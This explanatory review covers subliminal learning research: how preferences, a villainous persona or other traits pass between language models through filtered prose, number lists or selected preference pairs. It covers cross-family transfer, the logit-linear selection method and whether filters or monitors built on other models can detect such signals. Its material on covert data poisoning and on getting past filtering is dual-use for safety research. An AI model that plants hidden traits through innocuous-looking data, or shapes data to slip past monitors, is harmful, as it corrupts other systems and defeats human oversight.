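Transfer across families through ordinary text counts against the condition only if the text is unrelated to the trait, and in the best-known cases the two are probably still faintly connected. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, preferences passed through ordinary prose between models from different companies about as well as within one model. Experiments with number lists have not shown this. But prose can carry a preference through associations that any model learns from English text, like the one between "seven" and "eight".

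### Short answers written by Gemma

In November 2025, researchers at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, published *Subliminal Learning Across Models*. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer everyday instructions while expressing love for one of five targets: Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that referred to the target, first with keyword filters and then with a language model that had been told the target.

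The researchers trained four students on the remaining short answers: Gemma 3 12B itself, the smaller Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 14B and OLMo2 13B. At the start, the students almost never named the target as their favourite religion, place or leader. By step 300, they consistently named it more often, and the researchers did not see a markedly weaker effect in students from other families. Control students trained on clean data stayed close to the untrained models.

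Sometimes the students came to prefer something close to the target. Students trained on the pro-Stalin answers often preferred Lenin, and those trained on the pro-British answers sometimes came to love Ireland. After the second round of filtering, students trained on the Catholic answers mentioned Catholicism far less, but they came to prefer Eastern Orthodoxy. The researchers did not count these related preferences as successes, so their scores understate how much the data changed the students.

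The near misses suggest that the answers conveyed a general impression of the target. Text without any specifically Catholic reference could still suggest an old and ceremonious form of Christianity, which describes Orthodoxy equally well. The misses don't prove this, because a model represents Stalin and Lenin in similar ways, so even a meaningless push towards one could make the other more likely. The effect of the filter is better evidence, because if the signal had been an accident of Gemma's weights, there is no obvious reason why removing answers that seemed Catholic to another model would have redirected the students to a neighbouring religion.

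Some of the surviving answers contain hints. Asked for a colour that describes joy, the Catholic teacher chose gold and the British teacher chose cornflower blue. The Catholic teacher compared homework to a thorny crown, and the British one compared winter to a grey tweed cloak. These were among the most obvious examples, and the researchers acknowledge that their setup "isn't strictly subliminal". Draganov and colleagues continued this work in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a paper on data poisoning, and again found transfer across model families, as Feng and colleagues report.

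### How much meaning is left in the text?

A commenter on the LASR post gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the text of the post with the target blanked out and 1,000 answers from each dataset, without the most obvious ones, and asked it to guess the target. The LASR researchers had run a similar test in which they said only that someone might have poisoned the data, and they reported the results for three of the datasets.

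| Target | Guess when told about the experiment | Guess when told only of possible poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Correct | Wrong (a plan to weaken design skills) |
| New York City | Correct | Wrong (a plan to promote hallucinations) |
| Stalin | Russia | Russia, against Western values |
| Catholicism | Wrong | Not reported |
| Reagan | Wrong | Not reported |

The commenter tried each dataset only once with the model's reasoning on and once with it off, and suggested that Opus might be inclined to guess countries and famous cities. Still, a capable reader who knew what to look for could identify at least two of the targets. A sound counterexample requires data without detectable traces of the trait, so those two datasets do not qualify. The wrong guesses for Catholicism and Reagan do not show that their datasets qualify, since a better reader or more attempts might have found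 traces.

Feng and colleagues searched the Catholic data from *Phantom Transfer* for a list of words that point towards Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment". About 1 in 200 answers contained a listed word. They then had a different language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge a sample of the answers using the original instructions. It rejected about half of the answers that contained a listed word and 2% of the others.

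They also generated a new version of the dataset with the same teacher and filtered it with Gemini. At LoRA rank 1, a Gemma student trained on this version named Catholicism about half as often as one trained on the original data. At the rejection rates above, the stricter judge would have removed only about 2% of the original answers, so a few suggestive answers may account for much of the effect. But this was a single run on newly generated text, so part of the difference could be chance.

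The transfer that remained could come from hints too faint for Gemini to notice or from quirks shared by Gemma models. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since teacher and student were both Gemma models. Feng and colleagues favour the first explanation for transfer across families, citing a 2026 post by Casademunt and colleagues whose title attributes phantom transfer to "extremely subtle semantic cues".

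### Numbers compared with prose

Avidan Shah and colleagues studied influence through both numbers and natural language in *Covert Influence Between Language Models* (June 2026). According to Feng and colleagues' summary, influence through numbers carried over to a different model less readily than influence through natural language. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) likewise write in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, in the wider literature, transfer is most consistent within one model but can cross models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

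This fits the distinction Blank and colleagues drew between effects that follow from a preference's meaning and effects that arise by accident from one model's weights. The first kind can appear easily in an answer about joy or winter but hardly at all in a list of numbers.

Letter counting is an exception, because it did not transfer between families even through ordinary prose. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, Nvidia's Nemotron counted letters no better than its control after training on a Qwen teacher's everyday answers, although training it directly on counting questions raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

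However, Nemotron scored lower before training than the Qwen student that improved. The correct answers were spread evenly over the eleven numbers from 0 to 10, so a model that always gave the same number would score about 9%. Nemotron's 9.8% was close to guessing, while the Qwen student already answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly. Strengthening a weak skill may be easier than creating one. But when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment within Qwen2.5-7B, which began at only 10%, their students still improved more than the controls, which counts against this explanation.

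A more likely reason is that skill at counting letters has no characteristic vocabulary. A love of Britain can influence the choice of a metaphor, but it is hard to see how the ability to count the letter "e" would change advice about a job interview in a way another model could learn from. If so, prose helps a trait cross families only when it can express something related to the trait, though one failed pair is weak evidence for this rule.

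### Selecting data instead of writing it

A trait can also pass when the teacher does not write any of the training text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. Their method, logit-linear selection, gives a teacher model a system prompt s that describes the trait and scores each pair by

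w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

where P is the teacher's probability for the whole answer. The score is positive if the system prompt makes the teacher lean further towards the preferred answer. For example, suppose the teacher normally considers the preferred answer twice as likely as the rejected one, and 2.2 times as likely when it has a prompt to love owls. The score is then log(2.2/2), or about 0.1. The student trains only on the highest-scoring pairs, without the system prompt.

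In a 2026 lecture, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty, one of the method's developers, described experiments that used OLMo2-7B as the teacher and a standard dataset for training helpful assistants. The researchers kept the top tenth of the pairs and removed any directly related to the trait. The traits included a fondness for an animal, a villainous persona and a habit of replying in a foreign language, which students acquired from English text. When asked about household budgets, one student warned of "the elephant in the bushes". Aden-Ali and colleagues report that the effects also appeared in students from other model families.

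The quirks of a teacher's own writing cannot explain these results, because the answers already existed. Those quirks could still influence which pairs the teacher selects, but a selection based only on them would be unlikely to affect a student from another family.

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the transfer with an approximation

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

in which φ(s) is a list of perhaps ten thousand numbers that represents the system prompt, ψ(p, r) is a list of the same length that represents the prompt and answer, and the angle brackets denote their inner product. Most pairs have a small positive or negative connection with any given trait. Selecting many slightly positive ones adds up to a strong push. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on Shetty's lecture, add the assumption needed for transfer between models, which is that ψ is approximately the same in all of them.

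This account gives the starting weights no special role. Syla and Li cite measurements by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, who found that the structure behind the approximation was absent in a model with random weights and emerged during pretraining. What the models have in common would then come from learning similar language, whether or not they started from the same random weights.

However, the theory can predict too much transfer. Syla and Li also apply it to number lists, and if ψ were equally universal for numbers and prose, a preference for owls should cross families as easily through either. It does not, so the relation between numbers and traits must differ between models much more than the relation between sentences and traits does. The formal guarantee Shetty presents also assumes that the teacher is close to the student's starting model. The evidence for transfer between unrelated models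 therefore comes from the experiments, and the theory only makes their results less surprising.

### The dispute over the name

One commenter on the LASR post objected to its title, wanting to reserve "subliminal learning" for transmission that does not cross models and to call the Gemma results "subtle generalization". The practical reason was that a monitor built from a different base model might never be able to detect a signal that depends on one model's weights, whereas a good monitor might learn to recognise a signal that many models can learn from.

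The LASR researchers replied that the mechanism could be the same in both cases. Each training example nudges the student, and the nudges add up if they point in roughly the same direction. With filtered prose, that direction is similar across models, but with numbers it apparently is not. Another commenter thought there were two mechanisms, because tweed is linked to Britain in the world, while a number may be linked to an owl only inside one model.

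Both sides can be right, since one describes how the student learns and the other describes where the correlation comes from. Some evidence suggests that the learning is similar. Feng and colleagues found that weight penalties strengthen transfer through filtered prose, as they do through number lists, and that low-rank adapters transmit more than full fine-tuning whether the data is numbers, prose or selected preferences. But the same training choices would probably help a student learn any faint and consistent pattern, so these results do not show where the correlation comes from.

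If "subliminal learning" means transmission that does not cross model families, then it requires related models by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. A preference that passed from Pythia to OLMo through number lists would count as something else. It is better to define the term by whether the data has an evident connection with the trait, and to leave open how the models are related.

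Whether a trait is evident in the data still depends on the reader. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make Qwen2.5-7B most likely to produce a particular set of number lists, without training a student. Given lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, their method recovered a prompt describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The method named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs across four animals. The lists therefore contain enough information to identify the trait, but extracting it required the model's own probabilities.

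### Does crossing models prove that a signal has meaning?

Testing an unrelated student can seem to show what kind of signal the data contains. On this reasoning, if the trait passes to that student, the data must contain a meaningful hint, and if it doesn't, the signal must be specific to the teacher's base model. One commenter on the LASR post reasoned this way, expecting real-world associations to pass between models and accidental ones not to.

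The positive results with numbers undermine the first half of this reasoning. Preferences for animals passed between separately pretrained models through number lists, and nobody has identified a hint in those lists that a reader could use. Inferring from the transfer alone that such a hint exists, perhaps a cultural association like the snowy owl on plate 121, would be circular, because it assumes that only meaningful signals can pass between the models. The transfer shows only that the two models respond to some pattern in a similar way.

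A failure to transfer across families isn't conclusive either, since the training settings may have caused it. Hu and colleagues recovered the trait from some datasets that had not changed even a student with the same base model as the teacher, so the information was in the data although the student had not acquired the trait.

The size of the transfer is more informative than whether any occurs. If an unrelated student acquires nearly as much of the trait as a copy of the teacher does, as with Gemma's short answers, the transfer probably depends on associations that teacher and student both learned from ordinary language. A much smaller effect in the unrelated student, as with numbers, suggests that most of the signal is specific to the teacher.

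Researchers also need evidence, independent of the transfer, that the data carry meaning. For the Catholic data, they could repeat Feng and colleagues' stricter filtering with both a Gemma and a Qwen student. If faint religious hints carry the preference across families, removing them should weaken it in both students. The drop should be proportionally larger in Qwen if Gemma also receives a signal specific to its own family.
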